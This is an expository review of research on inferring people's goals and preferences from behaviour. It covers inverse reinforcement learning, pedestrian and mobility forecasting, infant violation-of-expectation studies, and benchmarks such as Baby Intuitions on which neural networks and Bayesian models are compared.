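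Their simplest example sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. This reward always fits the behaviour, because it only rewrites the behaviour as a score. For the visitor, it means that she likes the left button, so it predicts that she will still press left 88% of the time after the engineer swaps the wires. If she wanted the garden, she will press left only 12% of the time.

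Assumptions about planning can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. They also describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and so could infer what the players believed about the effects of their serves.

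Some economists try to recover wants and beliefs together. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people who find it costly to pay attention and may start with false beliefs. Under this model and some conventions about scale, a researcher can infer people's preferences, their cost of attention and even their mistaken beliefs from their choices. But if the researcher does not know the initial beliefs, some of the preferences can be only partly determined. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) studies similar agents in two or more environments and obtains a range of possible preferences and attention costs.

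### What more behaviour cannot settle

Swapping the wires does not reveal whether the visitor chooses well or badly. If β is −1 and the signs of a and b are reversed, she dislikes the garden and tends to choose what she dislikes, but the formula still gives the same percentages both before and after the wires are swapped. The same reversal works in every other environment, so no amount of observed behaviour can rule it out. Doubling β and halving every reward also leaves all her choices unchanged.

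Some wants never affect a choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that no number of experts is enough to identify the full reward when the environment contains variables that their actions cannot influence. For example, someone may love sunny days, but if she can't change the weather, adding a reward for sunshine changes none of her decisions.

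*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof of the general point. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same records of a person, but she prefers a different action in each. Any method that infers her preference from the records alone must be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds, however long the records are. A reliable statement of what she prefers would resolve the ambiguity, as would a suitable intervention or a justified restriction on which worlds are possible.

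What a person says she wants may not be reliable evidence of her goal, because speaking is also behaviour. A person who wants B but wrongly chooses A might also ask for A. Her request helps only if we assume that people are better at saying what they want than at choosing it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) brings in outside information differently, by training a system on examples of behaviour for which the rewards are already known. The system can then learn how poor choices relate to what people want, but somebody has to supply the known rewards.

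### The assumptions people share

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts alone. They propose building a few such assumptions into the system and inferring the rest from data.

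When a goal is simple, assuming that people usually choose what they want is enough to rule out the possibility that someone who picks A really wants B. Few would dispute that assumption for someone walking to a café. It helps much less with a smoker who accepts 88% of the cigarettes she is offered and says she wants to quit. She may want to smoke, or she may want to quit but choose badly, and observers who agree on everything she did can still disagree about which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people sometimes change their minds about which of their own choices were rational.

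Any workable assumption about planning will also be partly false. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that standard models ignore much of what psychologists know about how people treat risk and delay. They derive exactly how far behaviour can depart from several of these models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

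A predictor trained on what people write might also learn the shared assumptions, because it has to predict how people explain one another's behaviour. If a story describes a man who drives home without the wine, the next sentence is more likely to say that he forgot it than that he never wanted it. The predictor could then represent people's usual account of wants and mistakes as another fact about people. A designer who wanted a planner to use that account would still have to choose it over the others that fit the same behaviour.

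## Forecasting where pedestrians will walk

The theorems about inferring goals assume an observer who already knows how a person behaves in every situation. Engineers who forecast where pedestrians will walk start with much less, usually a few seconds of someone's positions, and they have tested which additional information makes the forecasts more accurate. If accurate prediction required a model of what people want, forecasting methods without one should do badly.

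In the most common version of the task, a program receives a pedestrian's last eight positions, recorded every 0.4 seconds, and predicts the next twelve. Researchers count this as 3.2 seconds of observation and 4.8 seconds of forecast. They score the result by the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted positions p̂ and the real positions p:

ADE = (1/12) Σ<sub>k=1…12</sub> ‖p̂<sub>t+k</sub> − p<sub>t+k</sub>‖.

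The final displacement error is the distance at the twelfth step alone. Suppose a woman walks straight ahead at 1.25 metres per second, and the forecast has the right direction but a speed of 1 metre per second. The prediction falls another 0.1 m behind her at every step, so the final error is 1.2 m and the average error is 0.65 m.

### Assuming that people keep walking

The simplest serious way to forecast a pedestrian's path is to repeat their last step twelve times. This rule needs no training and uses no information about destinations, obstacles or other people. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) compared it with neural networks on recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes, including university campuses and pedestrian zones. They trained each network on four scenes and tested it on the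 fifth.

| Forecaster | Forecasts per person | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED, a recurrent network | 1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SR-LSTM, a network that models interactions | 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Constant velocity with random changes of direction | 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Social GAN, a network that generates varied paths | 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

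When a forecaster produces 20 paths, researchers by convention score only the path closest to the one the pedestrian took. To produce 20 paths, Schöller and colleagues extended the pedestrian's last step in straight lines, turning each by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. One of these lines is often close to the real path, even though the method uses no information about where the pedestrian is going. Social GAN had a lower average error than this method in three of the five scenes, but a higher error overall because it did much worse in the other two.

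The researchers found that one reason was that the networks had learned how people walked in particular places. In the scene outside a hotel, most people walked up or down the picture, while in the other four scenes most walked across it. A basic network trained on those four had an average error of 1.59 m at the hotel. When the researchers gave it each pedestrian's steps instead of positions on the map, the error fell to 0.45 m. When they also rotated the training paths at random, it fell to 0.30 m, close to the 0.27 m error from assuming constant velocity. The network had learned a regularity in people's behaviour that became misleading under the distribution shift to the hotel.

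Schöller and colleagues found that the earlier part of a pedestrian's path added almost nothing to the forecast. In the two networks they examined, the latest step accounted for 68% and 80% of the influence on the forecast, and the step before it for only about 8%. When they retrained the networks on the latest step alone, the average error changed from 0.42 to 0.41 m in one and from 0.41 to 0.40 m in the other. With these errors, the networks were almost as accurate as a forecast that assumes constant velocity, and they may well have learned roughly the same rule.

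Information about other pedestrians did not help either. Adding the past positions of the twelve nearest people raised the two networks' errors to 0.47 and 0.45 m. Even when given those people's true future positions, both networks had an average error of 0.44 m, slightly worse than with no neighbours. In one case, a network predicted that a pedestrian would walk straight into a group of people standing still, although it had received their positions. The researchers conclude that interactions are either too complicated to predict or too rare to affect the average much.

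None of these experiments gave a network the pedestrians' destinations, so they do not measure how much knowing a destination would improve a forecast. But they suggest why a forecaster can do well without knowing it. Somebody on her way to a café is usually already walking towards it, so over five seconds her velocity provides most of the information that her destination would. Knowing her destination helps when she is about to change direction. In one of the illustrated scenes, the worst constant-velocity forecast was for a pedestrian who suddenly turned sharply, and nothing in his earlier positions indicated that he would.

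An average over all pedestrians also gives little weight to turns. Suppose 5% of people turn, and a straight-line forecast is wrong by 3 m on average for them. Perfect knowledge of their goals would then lower the overall error by at most 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 m. That small improvement greatly understates how much a robot in the path of one of those people would need to know that person's goal.

### Choosing a destination before a path

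Straight-line forecasts become less useful as the horizon grows, because people reach corners and doors. Mangalam, An and colleagues (2020) extended the forecast to as much as a minute in *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting*. They distinguish uncertainty about where a pedestrian is going, which she could resolve if asked, from uncertainty she shares, such as whether a cyclist will get in her way. Their network, Y-net, handles the two in turn.

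Y-net starts from an overhead picture of the scene, in which another network has labelled each area, and a map of the pedestrian's past positions. One part of Y-net uses these to produce a probability for every point where she might be at the end of the forecast. Y-net then picks 20 likely endpoints, spread out to cover different possibilities, and a waypoint for each. A second part fills in the path. During training, the researchers give this second part the real endpoint and waypoint, so that it learns how people get to a given place.

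On the five scenes that Schöller and colleagues used, Y-net had an average error of 0.18 m and a final error of 0.27 m, counting the best of 20 forecasts. The best earlier network in the comparison had errors of 0.19 and 0.41 m. Almost all the improvement was in the final position, as expected from a method that concentrates on endpoints. The 2019 ranking did not last, although Y-net also receives the layout of the scene, which the constant-velocity rule ignores.

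The differences are larger over 30 seconds. On drone recordings of the Stanford campus, Y-net's average error was 48 pixels, against 72 for an earlier network called PECNet, and its final error was 67 pixels against 118. A version of PECNet trained to forecast five seconds ahead and then run repeatedly on its own output had a final error of 750 pixels. Evidently, regularities that predict the next few steps well can produce large errors when a forecaster applies them repeatedly.

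These results are weaker evidence for goals than they look. PECNet and Y-net both predict an endpoint first, and only Y-net receives the layout of the scene, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of predicting a destination. Y-net also spreads out its 20 guesses, which accounts for about two fifths of its lead over PECNet. With ordinary sampling, its final error was 87 pixels. The 30-second comparison also lacks a constant-velocity baseline.

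A formal model of what walkers want doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate. Mangalam and colleagues also list a method based on inverse reinforcement learning. For 4.8-second forecasts, its average error on the drone recordings was 12.6 pixels, compared with 10.0 for PECNet and 7.9 for Y-net.

### A goal or a common endpoint

Y-net outputs its estimate of a pedestrian's destination, so the estimate is decodable without searching the network. The network uses this estimate to predict the path, and a planner could read it too. It remains doubtful whether this variable is a goal.

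Mangalam and colleagues define the "goal" as the pedestrian's position in the last frame of the forecast. They cut long recordings into consecutive pieces, each with five seconds of observation followed by the forecast period. Suppose a student takes 70 seconds to walk to the library. With a 30-second forecast, his walk becomes two pieces of 35 seconds. His "goal" in the first piece is wherever he is halfway through the walk, perhaps the middle of a lawn, and his "goal" in the second is the library. With a 60-second forecast, his "goal" becomes a point just short of the library. The "goal" therefore changes with the length of the forecast, even though the student wants to reach the library throughout.

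Y-net was tested on scenes outside its training data, so its endpoints must be more than a list of popular spots. It has to use the layout to predict where people are likely to end up. But the layout has only five useful labels: pavement, terrain, structure, tree and road. A café and a library are both structures, so if the café moved into the library building and the walls stayed where they were, the map would not change. Y-net can represent where someone will be in half a minute, which for many walkers is also where they want to be, but it cannot represent why they want to be there.

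A simpler forecaster gives even less reason to speak of goals. Han, Tse and Campbell (2019), in *Pedestrian Motion Model Using Non-Parametric Trajectory Clustering and Discrete Transition Points*, looked for the places where people's routes divide, join or change speed. Their program groups similar paths and finds stretches that two groups share. It cuts the paths where the shared stretch begins or ends, then repeats the process until there is nothing left to cut. The cuts cluster at what the researchers call transition points. For each point or stretch of path, the program counts how many walkers later pass through each of the others:

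P(i | j) = (walkers at j who later reach i) / (walkers at j).

In a simulated junction, for example, 43% of the walkers at one point went on to a second and 57% to a third.

Han and colleagues tested the method on 191 paths from a single camera on the Duke University campus, holding back a tenth of the paths at a time. In 95% of cases, the possibilities it predicted included the place where the walker ended up. A forecast that extended the walker's recent average velocity was right 39% of the time. After a walker left a transition point, the method took an average of 1.1 seconds to identify the next one.

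Much of the gap between 95% and 39% comes from the scoring. At the start of a path, the program can list many possible endings and is counted as right if the true one is among them, whereas constant velocity predicts a single line. The program was also tested in the place where it had trained. Local habits misled Schöller and colleagues' networks at the hotel, but here they helped the forecast.

The researchers describe transition points as reflecting pedestrians' decisions, but the program stores only paths, places and frequencies. If the café at the junction moved to the other corridor, the program would keep predicting that most people turn left until enough new recordings had changed the counts. Ordinary recordings rarely include such a change, so they seldom show whether people are trying to reach a place or just tend to end up there.

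### Predicting people's whereabouts across a city

Over days and weeks, people's routines make their movements easier to predict in some respects. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, analysed three months of billing records from 45,000 mobile-phone users. The records gave the nearest phone tower for each call, which located the user to within an area of about 3 square kilometres on average. From each user's hourly sequence of towers, the researchers estimated how uncertain the next location was, given all the earlier ones. The typical uncertainty was 0.8 bits, equivalent to a random choice between 2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74 places. If people had moved at random among the places they visited, it would have been about 6 bits, or 64 places.

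A standard inequality from information theory turns this uncertainty into Π, the highest success rate that any forecasting method could achieve for a person with N places:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1).

With N = 64 and Π = 0.93, the right-hand side is about 0.37 + 0.42 ≈ 0.8 bits, which matches the measurement. Song and colleagues therefore put the potential predictability of people's whereabouts at 93%. They made no forecasts, but they calculated that guessing a person's most frequent location for each hour of the week would be right about 70% of the time, and about 90% at night.

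The 93% comes from locations alone, without any information about why people go anywhere, but much of it reflects people mostly staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used phone locations from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study. At roughly the same scale of hours and kilometres, guessing that a person would not move was right 88.3% of the time. When they excluded the time people stayed put and predicted only where each person would go next, the upper limit on accuracy fell to about 71%. A rule that guessed the place most often visited after the current one was right 40% of the time.

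Many of the remaining failures involve places the person has never visited. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) found, in data from the same Copenhagen project, that 20 to 25% of moves were to new places and that people visited about 70% of their places only once. A person's first visit to a particular dentist's surgery cannot be predicted from their past locations alone. The appointment would explain the trip, but the evidence for it is in a calendar or a message, or sometimes in other people's movements. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study in which using friends' movements raised the accuracy of forecasts almost to the theoretical limit, while using those of strangers who visited the same places added little.

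Neural networks have since scored higher, often exceeding 80 to 90% accuracy in predicting a person's next location in a city, according to *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which audits such forecasters for memorised data. The paper describes the task as prediction on a grid of time steps, so predicting that someone will stay put can count as a correct forecast, as it did in the estimate of 93%. A network can often predict when a person will be at home or at work by memorising their timetable.

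### Forecasters in 2025 and 2026

Scores on the standard recordings keep improving rapidly. But leading methods often struggle in settings unlike their training data, according to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of forecasting for robots, cars and human movement. Wang and colleagues also complain that researchers usually test a forecaster separately from the planner that will use it.

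*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a robot used the same planner with different forecasts of where people would walk. Eighty participants in Michigan and Toulouse built towers of blocks at tables around a space 3.5 m square while the robot moved among them. Over 4.8 seconds, the constant-velocity forecast had an average error of 1.15 m in Michigan and 0.93 m in Toulouse. A transformer trained on one of the scenes from the older pedestrian recordings had average errors of 1.20 m and 1.09 m.

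Both forecasts had much larger errors than the 0.39 m from 2019, probably because of the setting. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers 3.5 m in about three seconds, so the forecast period often included both reaching a table and setting off again. Knowing which table someone was heading for might have helped a good deal, but the robot did not have the participants' goals.

Lower prediction error did not reliably make the robot better to be around. When the error was lower, people moved more smoothly, but they completed slightly fewer trips per second and did not report feeling more comfortable. The researchers point out that two forecasts with the same average error can cause different planning mistakes. For instance, if a forecast underestimates someone's speed, the robot may try to pass in front of her and block her path. The transformer produced smoother driving than constant velocity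 did, despite its higher error.

Other tests favour learned forecasts. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a forecaster that models social behaviour had a lower error than a constant-velocity forecast in eight of ten tests. It did worse in the last test, possibly because it overreacted to a dense crowd. The paper attributes the improvement partly to the forecaster's account of pedestrians' intent. But a better model of how people avoid each other could produce the same improvement, so lower error alone does not support that explanation.

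Some new planners still rely on constant velocity. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (Mundane, 2026) describes a robot that compares 512 possible courses of action for the next four seconds and avoids the areas ahead of moving pedestrians. It assumes that people walking in a straight line will continue at the same velocity. In 300 simulated trials the robot never hit anyone, while a version that treated people as stationary collided in up to 82% of trials. But the simulated pedestrians had no destinations for a better forecaster to infer. They walked in straight lines or circles, and the planner used the exact formula for the circles.

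In the densest crowds, Mundane's robot ran out of time in 59% of trials because it kept waiting for space to clear. Mundane suggests that estimates of pedestrians' goals could show which areas are about to clear. Such estimates might help the planner even if they made little difference to the average forecast error.

*A semantic belief-state world model for 3D human motion prediction* (Chaudhry, 2026) makes the strongest claim about what such a forecaster contains. The model predicts whole-body movement and keeps an internal state that it can update without seeing further frames. Chaudhry says this state encodes "intent", arguing that the model's representation of the body already includes human anatomy, which should leave the state free to record what drives the movement.

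The experiments measure how well the model predicts movement, not whether it represents what the walker wants. After observing 30 frames, the model predicted the next 15 with an average joint error of 61 mm, compared with 70 mm for the nearest competitor. It also froze in a fixed pose much less often than versions with parts removed. When Chaudhry altered one of the internal variables in the middle of a forecast, the phase of the movement changed, such as the point reached in a stride. This is evidence that the model uses the variable in prediction, but the phase of a stride is not something the walker wants. The model's forecasts also spread out when the early frames fit several continuations. Chaudhry calls this "intent ambiguity", but uncertainty about the next movement would have the same effect.

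Chaudhry reports no test with labelled intentions. An experimenter could record people reaching for a cup or for a telephone beside it, and check whether the model's internal state distinguishes the two before their arms begin to move differently. If it did, replacing one state with the other should redirect the hand's predicted movement. The experimenter would also have to move the cup to tell a wish for it from a habit of moving to the left. Chaudhry's model could not respond to that change, because its input describes only the body, not the objects in the room.

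## Predicting simple agents that seek objects

Psychologists who study infants have run this kind of test since 1998, when Amanda Woodward published an experiment that distinguishes reaching for an object from a habit of moving in one direction. Infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left, and never for a toy bear on the right. Both "reaches for the ball" and "reaches to the left" fitted everything they saw. Woodward then swapped the toys, so the first description predicted a reach to the right and the second a reach to the left.

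In *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, the hand repeated its reach until the infants had grown used to it and their looking time had dropped to a set level. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand went to the old place and took the other toy than when it followed the first toy to its new place, even though the reach to the old place looked more like the earlier ones. Nine-month-olds who had instead watched an inanimate object about the size of an arm touch the toy did not show this pattern.

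The method, called violation of expectation, treats longer looking as a sign of surprise, and surprise as a sign of what the infant had predicted. Researchers dispute how much can be inferred about the prediction from looking times. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes an experiment in which a toy moved to a new place while the actor who had left it was away. Fifteen-month-olds looked longer when she came back and searched the new place than when she searched the old one. Some researchers conclude that infants track beliefs, while others think they predict the search correctly from something simpler.

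Woodward's swap is also ambiguous. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that when someone picks one object over another, researchers usually assume that infants see her as wanting the first, though she may be avoiding the second. Someone who wants the ball and someone who avoids the bear would reach for the same toy both before and after the swap. Replacing the ball with a new toy would distinguish them, because only the person avoiding the bear would still have a reason to choose one toy over the other.

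### From infants to machines

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned Woodward's experiment and several others into a test for AI systems. Its videos show simple shapes on a grid, seen from above. One shape is the agent, which moves, and others are objects it can go to. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, which show how this agent behaves, followed by a test trial.

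In the preference task, the agent starts from the same spot eight times and always goes to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same part of the grid. The objects then swap places. In one version of the test trial, the agent goes to its usual object in the new place. In the other, it goes to the usual place, where the other object now is. The researchers measure a model's surprise by its prediction error on the frame it predicts worst. They count the model as right if its surprise is greater for the second version, so guessing scores 50%.

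One of the models they tested predicts video. A recurrent network condenses the eight familiarisation trials into a summary of the agent, and a second network uses this summary and the current frame to predict the next frame. The researchers trained the model on 80% of 28,000 episodes. In 10,000 of these episodes, an agent crosses the grid to a single object. In another 10,000, two objects lie beside the agent, which takes the same one every time. The rest introduce new agents, and barriers that a key can remove. To pass the preference test, a model has to combine what it learned from the first two kinds of episode and predict that an agent will cross the grid to the object it prefers.

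The video predictor had low error on held-out training episodes, but it scored 47.6% on the preference task. In about 70% of trials, it predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever the agent had done before. A simpler network, trained to predict the agent's moves, scored only 26.3%. It had learned something like "reaches to the left" and predicted that the agent would return to the same place as before. The related benchmark *AGENT* (2021), which uses 3D scenes, varies the relative effort needed to reach each object to control for such shortcuts.

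The video predictor also failed to tell agents apart, scoring 50.3%. In this task, either an agent that has always chosen one object goes to the other object, or a new agent goes there. Only the first case should be surprising, since the new agent has shown no preference.

The network did far better at predicting routes. After watching an agent go around a barrier to reach an object, it had to predict which path the agent would take once the barrier had moved or gone. It scored 99.2% when the wasteful path was the familiar one, and 99.9% when the wasteful path took as long as the efficient one. But when the researchers compared an agent that had always moved efficiently with one that had taken detours when nothing was in its way, the score fell to 50.1%. A wasteful path should be surprising only from the first agent, but the network treated the two alike. It could have reached 99% by learning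 that shapes take the shortest way to an object, a behavioural regularity that requires no knowledge of the particular agent.

Infants seem to connect routes with goals more closely than the video predictor does. In *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, an agent repeatedly went around a wall to reach the only object in the scene. Infants could use this efficient detour to reason about the agent's goal, even though they had never seen it choose between objects. The video predictor handled detours almost perfectly, but this did not help it predict where an agent was going.

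These results count against the claim that a network must model goals to predict accurately, at least when accuracy means low error on situations like those in training. The network may still have learned something about preferences, because it did well in the training episodes where both objects lay beside the agent, and predicting those required information about which object the agent usually took. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the test trials may have been too long for the recurrent network to handle. If so, the network could use the agent's preference to predict behavior over one step but not over twenty, which is much less than representing a ranking that guides the agent's choices across many situations.

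### What the infants did

The benchmark's answer key assumes that infants would pass every task. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested this by showing the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In the main experiment, 47 to 49 infants saw each task. The infants looked longer when an agent went to a new object in the usual place (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a wasteful path (p = 0.008). A smaller experiment had given the same two results.

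On the other four tasks, the infants did not show the pattern in the answer key. They looked no longer when the familiar agent changed objects than when a new agent took the object the first had ignored. If anything, they looked longer at the new agent, perhaps because it was new. Their surprise at a wasteful path also did not differ detectably depending on whether the agent had been efficient before.

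The video predictor's scores of 50.3% and 50.1% show that it does not track individual agents, but they don't show that it does worse than infants. The preference task is the one where infants succeeded and the networks failed.

### A model with goals built in

Tan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, wrote goals into their model by hand. For each agent, the model estimates the probability that each object will be the agent's next goal, and how efficiently the agent moves (β). It assumes that an agent with a goal follows the exponential rule from inverse reinforcement learning, except that moves are more likely when they make the goal easier to reach. The model uses this rule to work out which goal and which β make the observed moves likely.

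A small calculation shows why this suits the benchmark. Suppose the model starts with a count of one past choice for each of two objects. After the agent makes eight trips to the blue object, the probability that blue is the next goal is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.9. If the agent then goes to the red object, that probability drops to about 0, a change of 0.9. If it goes to blue, the change is only 0.1. For a new agent, the probability starts at 0.5, so either choice changes it by 0.5. Tan and colleagues use such changes as one of three measures of surprise, and here their order matches the answer key. When a wall encloses the preferred object, the model removes that object from the options and divides its probability among the rest.

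The model scored 99.7% on preferences, 99.2% on telling agents apart and 96.6% on inefficient agents. The agents' goals can be decoded from the model because the researchers gave goals a separate variable. The model uses this variable to make predictions, and a planner could read it directly.

The model had a good deal of help from the researchers, who supplied the rules of the grid and tuned the measures of surprise on artificial episodes. It also reads exact positions from the benchmark's data, although a version that extracts them from 3D scenes performed similarly. And β is always positive, so the model never considers an agent that tends to move away from what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot rule out such an agent. The scores show that modelling goals is enough to make these predictions, but not that a network trained to predict would learn to model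 goals by itself.

### Later networks

Newer networks trained on the same kind of material have closed part of the gap. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions About Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, tried a transformer that predicts both the frames and the agent's coordinates. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, trained a transformer to predict only the next frame. On held-out training episodes, this second transformer's squared error was about a fifth of the average squared difference between consecutive frames.

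| Task (% correct, chance is 50) | Video predictor, 2021 | Transformer with coordinates, 2022 | Next-frame transformer, 2024 | Bayesian model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual object in a new place | 47.6 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 99.7 |
| Telling agents apart | 50.3 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 99.2 |
| Efficient path | 99.2 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
| Inefficient agents | 50.1 | 29.5 | 80.4 | 96.6 |
| Key needed to free the object | 62.9 | 82.1 | 21.4 | 99.7 |

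Both transformers pass Woodward's test most of the time, so training for prediction can produce a network whose predictions depend on the object rather than its location. But neither transformer can tell agents apart. A network would get these scores if it had learned that whatever moves in this video goes to the blue object, which is a rule about the scene and attributes nothing to a particular agent.

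The errors suggest other shortcuts too. Hein and Diepold found that their model tended to rely on peculiarities of the training data. In the task with the key, Li and colleagues' transformer often predicted that the barrier would vanish before the agent had reached the lock. The researchers think it had learned how many frames usually pass before a barrier disappears, which worked in training but failed when the agent had further to travel.

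A learned model can tell agents apart. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) combined a transformer with a network that represents the scene as a graph in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*. They report the best results at the time on three of the benchmark's five tasks and say that their model, unlike earlier ones, ties preferences to specific agents.

No scores for the leading systems of 2025 and 2026 seem to be available on this benchmark or on *AGENT*, so it is unclear whether the failures persist. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) still describes neural networks as limited at attributing goals, but it relies on earlier studies, the latest of them from 2024. The networks in the table are tiny by current standards and were trained only on moving shapes, so current general-purpose models would probably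 do much better. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) tested models that take both images and text, partly with cartoons from this line of research. According to its title, they did better at judging what people want than what people see. But such models were also trained on a vast amount of text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so their success would not show that predicting movement is enough.

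### When surprise misleads

Two of Li and colleagues' new tasks show how a high score can wrongly suggest that a network tracks what agents know. In one, an agent watches another shape move the agent's goal object to a different room. The transformer predicted that the agent would look in the new room, and scored 97.5%. In the companion task, the agent is away during the move, so it should look in the old room. The transformer scored 2.4%, because it predicted that the agent would go to the object whether or not the agent had seen it move.

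Surprise scores can also make a model look worse than it is. The transformer scored 58.3% on another task, in which an agent should approach a bystander rather than a shape that has just blocked its way. In one episode, the transformer's predicted frames showed the agent approaching the bystander but put it at the wrong corner. The score depends on error across the frame, so a misplaced shape counts against the model even when the predicted target is right.

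Researchers use the same method to test whether video models understand physics. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the underlying assumption that if a model's predictions capture how the world works, its prediction error, or surprise, should be lower for plausible videos than for implausible ones. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) asked whether the surprise occurs in the part of the picture where the impossible event is visible. They tested V-JEPA models, which predict an internal description of a video instead of its pixels, on pairs of possible and impossible events. For each pair, they compared the error over the whole frame with the error in that region.

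For one model, early in its training on video from cameras worn by infants and young children, the whole-frame and regional measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs, or 28.7%. The whole-frame score was right on 66 pairs, but on 19 of them the model's prediction error in the region where the impossible event happened was lower for the impossible video than for the possible one, so the correct answer came from errors elsewhere in the picture. By the end of training the two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs, though accuracy stayed near 50%. Xu and Cai's videos show physical events, not goals. But the Baby Intuitions score for video models also covers the whole frame, so a score slightly above chance is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about agents.

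### Finishing a delivery

A more direct test is to let a model continue the scene by itself and examine the result. *Animate Agent World Modeling Benchmark* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) builds such a test from more than 45,000 simulated trials of 50 seconds each. Two robots move around a room with three objects, such as a jug, a loaf or a backpack. Depending on the trial, they may carry objects to a stationary green cylinder, chase each other or wander at random. The models receive the position and orientation of everything that can move, so they don't have to interpret images.

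In the main test, a model receives a trial up to the moment a robot picks up an object, then simulates the rest. The robot always takes the object to the cylinder in these trials, so the part the model receives already determines the outcome. A separate program checks whether the object arrives at any point in the simulated future, even if it is late. None of the six ordinary models simulated more than half of the deliveries successfully, and two simulated fewer than a tenth.

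All the models predicted much better when they were given a few more frames, up to the point where the robot had set off with the object. A robot often changes direction when it picks up an object, but the models tended to predict that it would continue its earlier movement or stay where it was. After it had set off, predicting that it would continue in the same direction was usually enough. Constant-velocity forecasts of pedestrians likewise succeed when people keep walking in the same direction and fail when they change course.

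The cylinder never moves, so in these trials the rule "whatever a robot picks up ends at the cylinder" would have produced every delivery without any idea of the robot's goal. The models had not learned even this rule, so their failure can't be attributed simply to lacking an idea of the goal. They also got some of the physics wrong. They made objects drift or jump without a robot nearby, and fewer than 40% of their simulated pick-ups were physically plausible.

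Cross and colleagues also gave one network the true final state of each trial, and it did far better at completing deliveries. They conclude that a good world model should first predict events or goals and then fill in the movements. The improvement is unsurprising, because the test measures where things end up. It also does not show that the missing information has to take the form of a goal, since a final state is a set of positions, like the endpoints in Y-net, the pedestrian forecaster. A network called SGNet provides somewhat better evidence. It estimates the state ten steps ahead and uses its own estimate to guide the forecast. It was among the better ordinary models, though it still failed more often than it succeeded.

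### Behaviour as a program

Another approach deliberately leaves out goals. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. For example, you can predict what someone will do at a crossing from the rule "wait for the green light, then go", without knowing her destination. Their system, ROTE, gives a language model a record of what an agent has seen and done, and prompts it to write short Python programs that would behave the same way. It then weights the programs by how well they fit the record.

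Each program predicts one action at each step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. With the six actions in the researchers' grid world and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.1/5 = 0.02, so one extra mistake makes a program 45 times less likely than its rival. ROTE runs the most likely programs forward and combines their predictions.

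To test ROTE on people, the researchers asked 10 players to act out 10 scripts in the grid world, such as patrolling or moving blocks of one colour. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. Overall, ROTE predicted the players' next actions about as accurately as the observers did. It was more accurate than both a network trained to copy behaviour and a system that infers an agent's beliefs and goals.

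ROTE did better than the human observers on some repetitive patterns, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down" or moving in an L-shape. People were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and goal-directed tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The patrol has no obvious goal, so goals alone don't explain the difference. Jha and colleagues suggest that a stronger language model might write better programs, and the one they used is small by the standards of late 2026.

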